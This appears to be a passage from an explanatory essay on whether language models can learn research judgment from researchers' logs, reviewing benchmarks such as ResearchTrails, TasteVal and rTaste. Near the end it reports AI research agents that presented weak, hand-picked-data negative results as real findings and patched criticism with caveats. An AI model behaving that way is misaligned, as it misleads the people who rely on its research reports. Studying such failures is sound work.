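Even when the recorded reasons are true, a clone may learn their style without the skill behind them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller language models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the smaller models were about as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well. The smaller models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style. These models are now old, and they learned more from finished answers than from long reasoning.

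Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that training on reasoning can teach more than style, because their model solved more problems. One of their comparisons also shows how much it matters to match each thought to the right text. They mixed the same inferred thoughts with unrelated passages, without marking which text was thought. A model trained on this mixture could still learn from the mathematics in the thoughts, but not which thought led to which passage. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

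| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Passages rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Thoughts attached to their own passages | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Mixing the thoughts with unrelated passages kept about 85% of the gain on MATH but only about half of it on GSM8K. The MATH result suggests that a clone trained on research notes could score substantially higher on tests because the notes contain many useful facts about machine learning, even if it had learned little about how particular evidence leads to a particular experiment.

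### Changing the evidence

Researchers can test for that link by changing the evidence and checking whether the clone's reason and choice change together. Suppose a clone is given two versions of a project that differ only in the pattern of a loss spike. In version A, the spike returns at the same data file whatever the learning rate. In version B, it occurs at a different file each time and disappears at a lower learning rate. A clone that uses the evidence correctly should identify the file as the cause in version A and inspect it. In version B, it should identify the learning rate as the cause and lower it.

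| Stated reason | Choice | What the clone is probably doing |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Using the evidence for both |
| Changes | Stays the same | Writing a suitable reason, then taking the usual step |
| Stays the same | Changes | Using the evidence, but giving a stock reason |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Ignoring the evidence |

A clone that samples its answers will vary by chance, so the developers should run each version many times. Suppose the clone mentions the file in 90 of 100 runs of version A and 5 of 100 runs of version B, but inspects the data in 22 runs of A and 20 runs of B. It has then learned to write good reasons without acting on them. The developers should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. The clone of the stocking shoppers would fail this check, because its choice would change with the order while its explanation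 stayed the same.

A clone could still pass by using the evidence twice, once to write the reason and once, separately, to make the choice. Developers can check for this by changing the reason while keeping the evidence the same. Hu and Clune did roughly this when they gave their agent the solver's thoughts, and its actions followed them. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) discusses models whose intermediate thoughts are lists of numbers instead of words. Earlier studies had found that removing the thoughts from two such models, Coconut and CODI, barely changed their accuracy, especially on logic problems. Giving Coconut the thoughts from a different question also made little difference. The paper's own model, however, did become less accurate without its thoughts.

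Testing a research clone in this way would take few resources, since the developers would only need to edit logs, not run the experiments it chose. They would have to write the altered evidence carefully, though. If version A mentioned the file more often than version B, a clone could pass by repeating the most frequent word.

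## What happened when models were trained on real research records?

Gong and colleagues made the most direct attempt to imitate researchers' decisions, using the code histories of published machine learning projects. Their model got better at predicting what researchers did next, but nobody tested whether its suggestions led to better research. Other groups have trained models on researchers' ratings of ideas, on citations and on experimental results, which are better evidence of whether an idea was good.

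### From code changes to decisions

The ResearchTrails dataset is built from commits, the dated sets of changes that programmers save as they work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read each project's commits in order, along with the paper's title and abstract and the decisions it had already found. It classified each commit as irrelevant, part of an earlier decision or the start of a new one. For example, a decision to study a new version of a component might include commits that rewrite the component, update the training script and plot the results. If a commit's purpose was unclear, the model set it aside until later changes explained it. A program then checked that all code cited as evidence appeared in the history, and discarded decisions that had no valid evidence. This check cannot detect cases where the model misinterpreted real code.

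About 57% of the commits contained no research decision. Of the 13,271 decisions, 51% changed parts of the experiments, such as the datasets or measures, 39% changed the proposed method, and 9% were ablations or changes to the method's settings. The median project had 15 decisions.

One of the projects sped up image and text models by merging similar pieces of their input. On 3 April 2024 its researchers added a formula that set how similar two pieces had to be to count as neighbours. Eight days later they tried a fixed value instead, then went back to the formula. In May they tried reversing the formula and again went back. Presumably the original formula gave better results, but the dataset doesn't include them. A model trained to imitate this record can learn that researchers try variations and often undo them, but not which results should lead it to undo one.

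### Scoring a prediction

Gong and colleagues gave a model a project's earlier decisions and asked for the next one. A second language model, acting as a judge, then compared the prediction with the recorded decision. It gave up to two points for changing the same part of the project and up to two for doing the same kind of thing to it. These examples come from the judge's instructions:

| Recorded decision | Prediction | Same part | Same action | Score |
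|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the optimiser with AdamW (a particular optimiser) | Replace the optimiser | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Set the batch size to 32 | Set the batch size to 128 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Increase the batch size to 128 | Decrease the batch size to 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Replace the optimiser with AdamW | Replace the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The judge also rated whether the details matched, but Gong and colleagues left this out of the score because they consider two changes to the batch size strategically the same. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model can predict what kind of step comes next, but the details often require judgment too. In the loss-spike project, lowering the learning rate to 0.0003 and lowering it to 0.000003 would get the same score, though at the second rate the model might barely learn anything.

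The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was fairly consistent when it scored the same 100 predictions repeatedly, with a self-agreement of 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gong and colleagues also had Opus 5, an Anthropic model, write predictions meant to get particular scores. Paraphrases of the recorded decision got 4.00 and unrelated decisions got 0.10. Decisions that made a related change to a different part of the project averaged 2.39, somewhat above the intended 2. So the judge can rank clear cases, but this check doesn't show whether researchers would agree with it about less obvious ones.

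### Advice distilled from other projects

In their first set of experiments, Gong and colleagues had Opus 5 read the histories of 19 projects and write a page or two of advice, which they call a skill, on predicting a project's next decision. They gave this advice to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they hadn't trained, and tested its predictions on 134 other projects, using only the first one, two or three decisions of each. The table averages the scores over those three lengths.

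| Help given to the model | Score from GPT-5.6 Sol | Score from Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| Advice distilled from final papers | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| Advice distilled from histories in shuffled order | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| The two most relevant histories | 1.44 | 1.66 |
| Advice distilled from histories in the right order | 1.62 | 1.83 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, advice from the code histories raised the score by 0.290 over no help and by 0.286 over advice from the final papers. The histories therefore contain something useful for this task that the papers leave out. About nine-tenths of the gain disappeared when Gong and colleagues shuffled each project's decisions before distilling the advice, so most of the useful information was in the order of the decisions.

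Shuffling breaks the link between each choice and the situation that led to it, so it would hide good judgment too, and the result can't show that the model learned only workflow. The advice itself is better evidence of what the model learned. The advice is to check which pieces of a project already exist and predict the missing one. If there is a dataset but no way to measure success, the next decision will probably be to add a measure. If there is a method and a measure but no ablation, the next decision will probably be to ablate the newest setting. When no rule clearly applies, the model should predict another change of the same kind to the same object, which is close to the copycat problem written as a rule.

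These descriptions of how projects usually unfold are sensible, but they would apply equally well to good and bad projects. The advice also rules out predicting specific values or whether researchers will keep the next decision. If a researcher has just lowered the learning rate and the loss spike returns at the same data file, a model following the fallback rule would predict another change to the learning rate.

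Even the best average, 1.62, is well below the 2.39 that the judge gave to decisions written to be only related to the recorded one. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a project can go in many directions after one or two decisions. Predictions improved as the model was given more of a project, but levelled off after about three to five decisions.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Gong and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to look for patterns across projects, and several of these are advice about diagnosis. One is that when more than one mechanism could explain a result, researchers should build a small problem that separates them. In two simulated conversations, giving GPT-5.6 Sol such patterns led it to suggest finding out which component was at fault before trying a remedy, which the loss-spike researcher had failed to do. However, these conversations were only illustrative,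 and nobody ran the suggested experiments. The patterns also had to be general enough to write down, so they may be closer to a textbook's advice on experimental design than to an expert's sense of when to use it.

### Cloning the decisions

Gong and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the decisions themselves, using 375 examples from the early stages of 125 projects. The first stage of training was ordinary behavior cloning.

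Two measures tracked the clone's progress on held-out projects. The first was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each token of the recorded text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The second was the judge's score for the clone's own prediction. Perplexity kept falling throughout the five passes through the training data, but the score rose only until the third pass, from 1.03 to 1.20.

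Perplexity and the score can diverge because perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to the recorded decision, while the score depends on the decision the model writes. If training raises the probability of the recorded decision from 5% to 15% while another decision stays at 40%, perplexity falls but the model still predicts the other decision. The clone may also have learned to match the wording of the dataset's descriptions better, which lowers perplexity without improving the choice. A clone's falling perplexity therefore doesn't show that its choices are becoming more like the researcher's, let alone better.

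In the second stage, Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model proposed eight next decisions for each history, GPT-5.6 Sol scored them, and training made the model more likely to write those that scored above the average of the eight. On held-out projects, the average score from GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 1.20 to 1.51. The average score from Opus 5, which took no part in this training, also rose, from 1.33 to 1.64, which suggests that the model did not just learn to write what GPT-5.6 Sol scores highly.

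### Why a higher score needn't mean better judgment

The reward here measures how closely the model's choices match the researcher's, not whether they lead to good results, so a model that earned the maximum reward would choose no better than she did.

The model might even choose worse than an ordinary clone. In the first section's example of 100 loss spikes, researchers lowered the learning rate 60 times and made the right choice, inspecting the data, only 30 times. If a matching prediction scores 4 and any other scores 0, always lowering the learning rate scores 2.4 on average, while always inspecting the data scores 1.2. A clone would inspect the data at 30% of spikes, but reinforcement learning that rewards matching the researchers would push it towards never inspecting, much as lowering the temperature would. Gong and colleagues included a penalty for moving too far from the clone, which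 would limit this effect.

The judge's instructions also give a model as much credit for predicting a decision that researchers later abandoned as for predicting one that lasted. A model that proposes a better experiment than the one the researcher ran loses points for being different. Gong and colleagues used similarity because, as they acknowledge, it is still an open question how to evaluate an arbitrary research decision.

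Such a model could still remind a beginner to choose a measure before running more experiments, or help an AI agent stick to a sensible plan. Imitating an AI agent's records can also teach useful skills. Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, cloned GPT-5's work on machine learning tasks and improved two small models' benchmark scores by 9% and 12%. But ResearchTrails doesn't show whether a clone can tell a promising experiment from a poor one, because neither its input nor its reward contains any experimental results.

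### Learning what one researcher likes

Models can also learn taste from researchers' ratings of ideas. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 AI-generated ideas on a five-point scale. For each researcher, the team trained one model to predict the ratings, then used its predictions as the reward for training a second model to propose ideas. Each researcher compared ideas from the second model trained for them with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One preferred the trained model's ideas in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30. Even the pooled result, 36 of 60, could easily be due to chance.

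The rating models provide clearer evidence. A model trained on the first researcher's ratings correctly ordered 76.6% of the pairs of ideas that she had rated differently, and one trained on the second researcher's ratings correctly ordered 74.7% of the same pairs. Models trained on ratings from three language models scored only 54% to 67%. The two researchers' ratings therefore had much in common that the language models' ratings did not capture. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether this shared preference leads to better research.

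Researchers don't always agree so well. For *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare 15 pairs of proposals each. Some chose different proposals from the same pair, especially when each proposal was better on a different criterion. The paper's system leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, then learns how much each criterion matters to each researcher and any exceptions she makes.

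If one researcher in a laboratory prefers new concepts and another prefers methods with many uses, a model trained to imitate the whole laboratory's log will learn a mixture that suits neither. Labeling each choice with the researcher who made it would help the model predict those choices, but not determine whose preference leads to better results.

### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the measure of a paper's success instead of relying on any one person's preferences. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they formed 720,341 pairs, mostly in physics. The papers in each pair came from the same narrow field and about the same time, but one had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. They used reinforcement learning to train a model called Scientific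 Judge, which read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. The model received a reward for correct answers.

In testing, the model saw each pair of papers twice, with the order swapped, and had to be right both times. A model guessing at random would score 25%, and one always picking the first paper would score 0. This scoring rule explains why the smallest model scored only 5% before training, and means that part of the weaker models' improvement came from learning to answer consistently. The table gives results for a 30-billion-parameter model that was already fairly good.

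| Test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| More citations, held-out pairs from all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More online attention, as measured by Altmetric | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The trained model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, which got 81.6% on the held-out pairs. The trained model did just as well on papers published after its training data ended, so it hadn't just memorised which papers became famous. To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained another copy only on computer science papers. Its accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, so some of what it learned did transfer. Training on all fields raised accuracy in physics much more, by 16.8 points.

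One objection is that citations measure attention, which depends on more than quality. A paper on a popular topic has more potential readers, and researchers often cite a tool because everyone else uses it. Tong and colleagues' model uses similar reasoning. In one example, it chose a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimisation methods stay relevant for longer and the paper would gather more citations. The improvement on Altmetric scores also fits the objection, since a model that had learned to predict attention should do well on that test.

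Tong and colleagues reply that the combined verdict of a scientific community is a reasonable standard of taste, an idea they trace to the philosopher David Hume. They also tested pairs of papers linked to the same academic and published at about the same time, and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the model had learned more than a preference for well-known authors and popular subjects. They acknowledge that these controls can't remove every bias, and that some influential papers get few citations at first.

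For choosing experiments, the bigger problem may be that the model is given the abstract of a finished paper, which usually reports results that nobody has when deciding whether to start the project. The training data also include only completed, public papers. A model could therefore learn to recognise impressive results but not promising ideas that nobody has tried yet.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as the reward for a model that proposes follow-up ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When an untrained judge supplied the reward instead, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement over an even split didn't depend on the citation data. The panel judged only the written ideas, and Tong and colleagues note that without experiments its verdicts may not reflect the ideas' real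 potential.

### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model on experimental results. Each example has a research goal and two methods for reaching it, such as two ways to bypass a chatbot's safety training. The model predicts which method did better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them.

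They took both methods from the results of a single paper, so that differences between laboratories' settings wouldn't affect the comparison. This also avoids part of the selective-labels problem, because somebody had tested both options. Language models wrote the descriptions without mentioning results. They used the original papers to describe older methods, since a newer paper may describe them briefly or unfairly. This produced 6,000 training pairs. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after the knowledge cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1. People checked the test pairs against the papers.

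Before training, GPT-4.1 was correct about 52% of the time, even when it could look up earlier papers. Training on the results raised this to 77%. Wen and colleagues also trained the model on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, but its accuracy was only 48%. They suspect the model learned little from this because a model with near-chance accuracy reaches many correct answers through bad reasoning.

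The system was compared with 25 researchers on 45 difficult pairs in language processing. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| The best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The best researchers' figure is inflated, because Wen and colleagues picked them using their scores on these same pairs. The system still beat them, but by only two of the 45 pairs, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. The stronger finding may be that a group of specialists did no better than chance. If researchers are this bad at predicting results in their own field, a model that copied their predictions perfectly would be just as bad. But the researchers were judging short descriptions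 of other people's methods, and may do better on projects they know well.

A new method usually beats the older ones in the paper that introduces it, so the system could have learned to pick the newer method. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older method had won. They also tested 289 other features suggested by a language model, such as being more specialised. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when such a feature favoured the winner and 69% when it didn't. Superficial features therefore seem to influence the system without explaining most of its success, though Wen and colleagues can't rule out features they didn't test.

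The hardest test used 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and existing methods. Language models had proposed about half of the ideas and researchers the rest. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. That is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the result could still be due to chance. The sample was small because researchers had to carry out the ideas to get the answers, which took an average of 103 hours for each of the 35 ideas in the original set, or more than 3,600 hours in total. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, using results from public leaderboards.

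Predicting which method will score higher is an important part of research judgment, but it isn't enough for choosing an experiment. Rerunning the old learning rate on the reshuffled data would be worthwhile because the researcher can't predict the result. An accurate model could help her see which experiments to skip, but she would still have to decide which open questions matter.

Research logs could supply more training data of this kind if they included results. Entries 3 and 4 of the loss-spike project form a labelled pair, because the run with warm-up reached a loss of 3.1 and the run without it reached 3.3. A large project might contain dozens of such comparisons, including some that tested failed ideas and never appeared in a paper.

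## How can taste be told apart from familiar workflow?

A test of taste needs decisions where the usual step is wrong, such as how to respond to a loss spike that recurs at the same data file. It also needs a way to recognise a better step. An examiner could compare the model's suggestion with what experienced researchers prefer, ask someone who knows how the project ended to judge it, or run the suggested experiment. Running the experiment gives the best evidence but takes the most resources.

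### Agreeing with experts

Gong and colleagues scored a suggestion by its similarity to what the project's researchers did next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, instead used experts' preferences between AI safety research proposals. A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them.

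At first the researchers agreed little about which proposals were better. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other discussion pair had the same preference only 53% of the time. Recordings of the discussions showed some of the reasons. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

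To get a more reliable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, narrowly above chance. No other model did clearly better than chance.

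The filtering removed the proposals that researchers disagreed about, which may include the ones where taste matters most. Nobody carried out the proposals either, so a model with better taste than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Such a model is plausible, since the specialists whom Wen and colleagues tested did no better than chance at predicting results in their own field. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) has the same problem. Its eight models chose among possible follow-ups to existing research and often preferred one that the original authors hadn't recommended, whatever the order of the options. The models may have poor taste, or the original authors may have overlooked something.

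In TASTE, Baig and colleagues gave models in-context examples of the researchers' preferences. The examples helped some models but not others, and the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A model trained to imitate a laboratory's logged experiments could learn the same shortcut.

### Judging with hindsight

Anthropic tested Claude models' research judgment on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its own researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models read the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which had seen how the session turned out, then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice.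 It rated proposals from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Moments like these are useful because the obvious step often fails. But choosing moments where the researcher made a mistake makes the researcher much easier to beat, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose lowering the learning rate fixes 60 of 100 loss spikes, and an examiner keeps only the 40 it doesn't fix. A model that always recommends inspecting the data will seem to have good judgment on those 40, even if following its advice would have wasted an afternoon on each of the other 60.

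Anthropic ran the same test on a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some reassurance that the judge doesn't simply favour other Claude models. If the 64% and 20% figures held for all moments of each kind, about 68% of moments would have to be detours for the model to have the better suggestion half the time. Detours are presumably much rarer than that, so the model's suggestion would probably be better at fewer than half of all moments.

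Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew the result of the researcher's choice but had to guess what the model's would have led to. This is the selective-labels problem again. I find the rise from 51% to 64% more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

### Using forks in agents' records

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, found a way to observe the outcomes of both options. AI agents often make several attempts at the same task. Sometimes two attempts are equivalent up to some point, then take different directions, and only one succeeds. Their outcomes show which direction was better. The paper calls the point where the attempts diverge a decision fork, and it collects forks from agents' records in software engineering and machine learning research.

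They also used single attempts in which an agent abandoned one direction and finished the task with another. Research logs could provide similar examples. If a researcher lowers the learning rate, sees the spike return and then finds the fault by reading the data file, her log contains both a failed direction and a successful one.

Pan and colleagues discarded questions that all their judge models could answer from the wording alone, and questions where the full record didn't clearly support the label. This left 502 questions, 112 of them about research. As in Tong and colleagues' citation test, a model has to choose correctly with the two options shown in either order, so guessing scores 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7% across the two fields.

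Scores depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. Fourteen models averaged 62.3% when the record before the fork already contained a decisive fact, and 21.0% when only further work could settle the question. Letting two of the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

The low score on the hardest forks could mean that models lack foresight, or that nobody could have known which direction would work. Pan and colleagues tried to exclude forks decided by luck, and human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels on which they expressed a clear preference. But the reviewers already knew how the forks had turned out. We would need to know how often experts choose correctly before seeing the outcomes to tell whether the hardest forks measure taste.

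### Getting the same result with fewer experiments

TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, scores models by the results of experiments they choose. Its eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe one they didn't use. The aim is to select 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text well in all nine. Removing menus and spam is an obvious first step. Deciding how often to repeat the Zulu pages is harder, because they contain only 12 million tokens and every language counts equally.

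The model under test, called the Researcher, only describes experiments, and a second model, the Coder, runs them on a single processor. The Coder is always Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Monitoring models check messages in both directions to keep each side to its own job. The Researcher has 40 hours of processor time and sees a score for each submission, but a hidden test set determines the final score.

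Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then worked with the same Coder and budget as the models. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score / hours the model needs to reach the same score

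Suppose the expert reaches her final score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2, whatever it achieves in its remaining 20 hours. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts. The size of its lead is very uncertain because results varied so much between tasks.

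The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. A model that matches the expert in 10 hours instead of 20 doubles its multiplier even if its final score stays the same, so the two measures can grow at different rates. Models are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result early, but they are improving more slowly at going beyond it.

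A high score on TasteVal takes more than knowing the usual order of steps, since the experts knew that too, but it doesn't require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the models' official submissions with the literature, and none contained a component new to the field. Most submissions from the more efficient runs combined published methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so knowing which published methods to combine was enough to win.

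The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model could plausibly learn this habit from a log, because the repeated runs would appear in it.

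Jaffe and Sherburn caution that their tasks give much quicker and clearer feedback than most research, with scoring typically taking under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts it was compared with could still see their scores.

### Running every proposed experiment

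*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more freedom. Each of six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of several copies of itself. For each experiment, the model stated a threshold the result had to pass and the probability that it would. It then ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing.

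Kanke then had other AI agents attempt all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, because a research log usually has no results for the rejected options. Three language models judged whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was, and two checked whether it was new. They rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in ways few researchers would have thought of.

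So the models could propose good experiments, but it is less clear that they could pick the best of their own. Their top choice was the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, the experiment a model wrote down first did about as well. The top choice beat it by three percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

Comparing a model's ranking with the experiment it wrote down first is a good way to separate taste from workflow, because the models tended to write down the obvious experiments first. The first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of cases, and the fifth in only 35%. For one paper, all four of the larger models, alone and in teams, began with the same check of a correctness argument. If a model's careful ranking does no better than picking the experiment it wrote first, the ranking adds little judgment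 beyond a sense of what usually comes next.

The models' forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Lower is better, and a forecast of 70% for a test that passes scores 0.3² = 0.09. The models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the pass rate seen on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, forecast about equally well. The model that proposed the experiments had also searched the literature and could read the paper's code, but this didn't measurably improve its forecasts.

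Passing the threshold is a poor measure of success because the models set their own thresholds. In four cases, models tested the same idea on the same paper and got results that all the reviewers read as supporting it. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

The main weakness of Kanke's study is that language models made all the judgments of quality, after seeing the results, with no human researchers for comparison. The models were also told that every experiment would run. They might have ranked the experiments more carefully if the ranking had decided how to spend a limited budget.

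### Good engineering and poor judgment

Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to that of the best experts. It did far worse in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and processors for its experiments. The original papers' authors reviewed the agent's two papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

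The agents completed all the engineering without help. They also proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, so they knew roughly what to try. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had made or picked by hand, rejected the hypotheses, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

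The agents' response to criticism shows the difference between workflow and judgment especially well. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents followed the normal routine of getting a review and revising the paper, but they mostly added caveats where they needed to redesign the experiments.

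Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored highest on Pan and colleagues' forks. But they studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI agent had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might do better. Even so, the contrast with TasteVal suggests that a model that chooses experiments well when every attempt gets a score can still choose badly when it has to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

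In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report similar problems with older models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan four projects and Claude Code to carry them out. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

In some cases the models tested a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below the published figure, which made any comparison meaningless. They also tended to replace unfamiliar methods with common ones. In one project, the coding agent treated a slow training run as an error and switched to a simpler method, abandoning the idea the project was supposed to test. A model that has learned what researchers usually do could easily make this mistake, since simplifying the method is often a sensible response to a failing run.

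Trehan and Chopra suspect that such failures happen partly because published papers leave out failed attempts and practical know-how, some of which research logs could supply. But four projects without controlled comparisons can't show whether training on logs would have prevented the failures.

### Why these scores don't settle the question

None of these tests was designed to show how a model acquired its taste. Developers train models like Opus 5.5 on papers, code, human feedback and automatically scored tasks, and a TasteVal score doesn't measure how much each contributed. Good judgment isn't evidence that a model learned by imitation, since AlphaGo Zero became a superb Go player without training on human games. The models may also have seen very few complete experiment logs, so poor judgment isn't evidence against cloning them.

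Pan and colleagues come closest to testing whether records can teach taste. They told a teacher model which direction had turned out better at each fork between two attempts, then trained a student model on the teacher's reasoning. The student made better choices on new tasks and completed more unseen programming tasks. It improved because they used the outcomes to label the choices, which behavior cloning doesn't do. Cloning both original agents would have taught the student to take each direction about half the time, because at every fork one agent took the better direction and the other took the worse one.

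*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* likewise trained models on results. It reports that the models' ability to predict the better of two methods carried over to a separate dataset built in a different way. This makes it more plausible that research judgment can transfer, but it doesn't show whether models could learn that judgment from a log of choices alone.

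### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on published papers and another copy on the same papers plus the logs of the projects behind them. Both copies would then choose experiments for unfamiliar projects in laboratories that had supplied no logs. The same coding model would run all the experiments, as in TasteVal, and each copy would be scored on the results.

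The copy trained with logs and the papers-only copy would need the same amount of training, so the papers-only copy should get extra papers and code in place of the logs. Otherwise the copy with logs might do better because it had read more about machine learning. Even then, the logs might help only by supplying useful facts, such as which settings tend to make training unstable. To test this, a third copy could learn from the same logs with each decision attached to the wrong project. If it did as well as the copy trained on intact logs, the improvement wouldn't depend on learning which decisions suit which situations.

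The new projects should include some where the usual step fails, such as a loss spike that lowering the learning rate doesn't fix. Evaluators should also include, as a baseline, a simple rule that always takes the most common next step. They could then interpret the results as follows.

| How the copy with logs compares with the papers-only copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Predicts researchers' decisions better, but its projects turn out no better | It learned workflow or preferences |
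| Gets better results only in the laboratories that supplied the logs | It learned what suits their equipment, data and budgets |
| Gets better results elsewhere, but only when the usual step works | It learned a more reliable workflow |
| Gets better results elsewhere, even when the usual step fails | It learned judgment that transfers |

The test would need many projects. Suppose the papers-only copy succeeds in 40% of projects and the copy with logs in 50%. If one copy's success on a project doesn't help predict the other's, evaluators would need about 380 projects for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each attempt takes 40 hours of processor time, the two copies would use about 30,000 hours in total. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, this would cost about $76,000, not including the cost of running the models.

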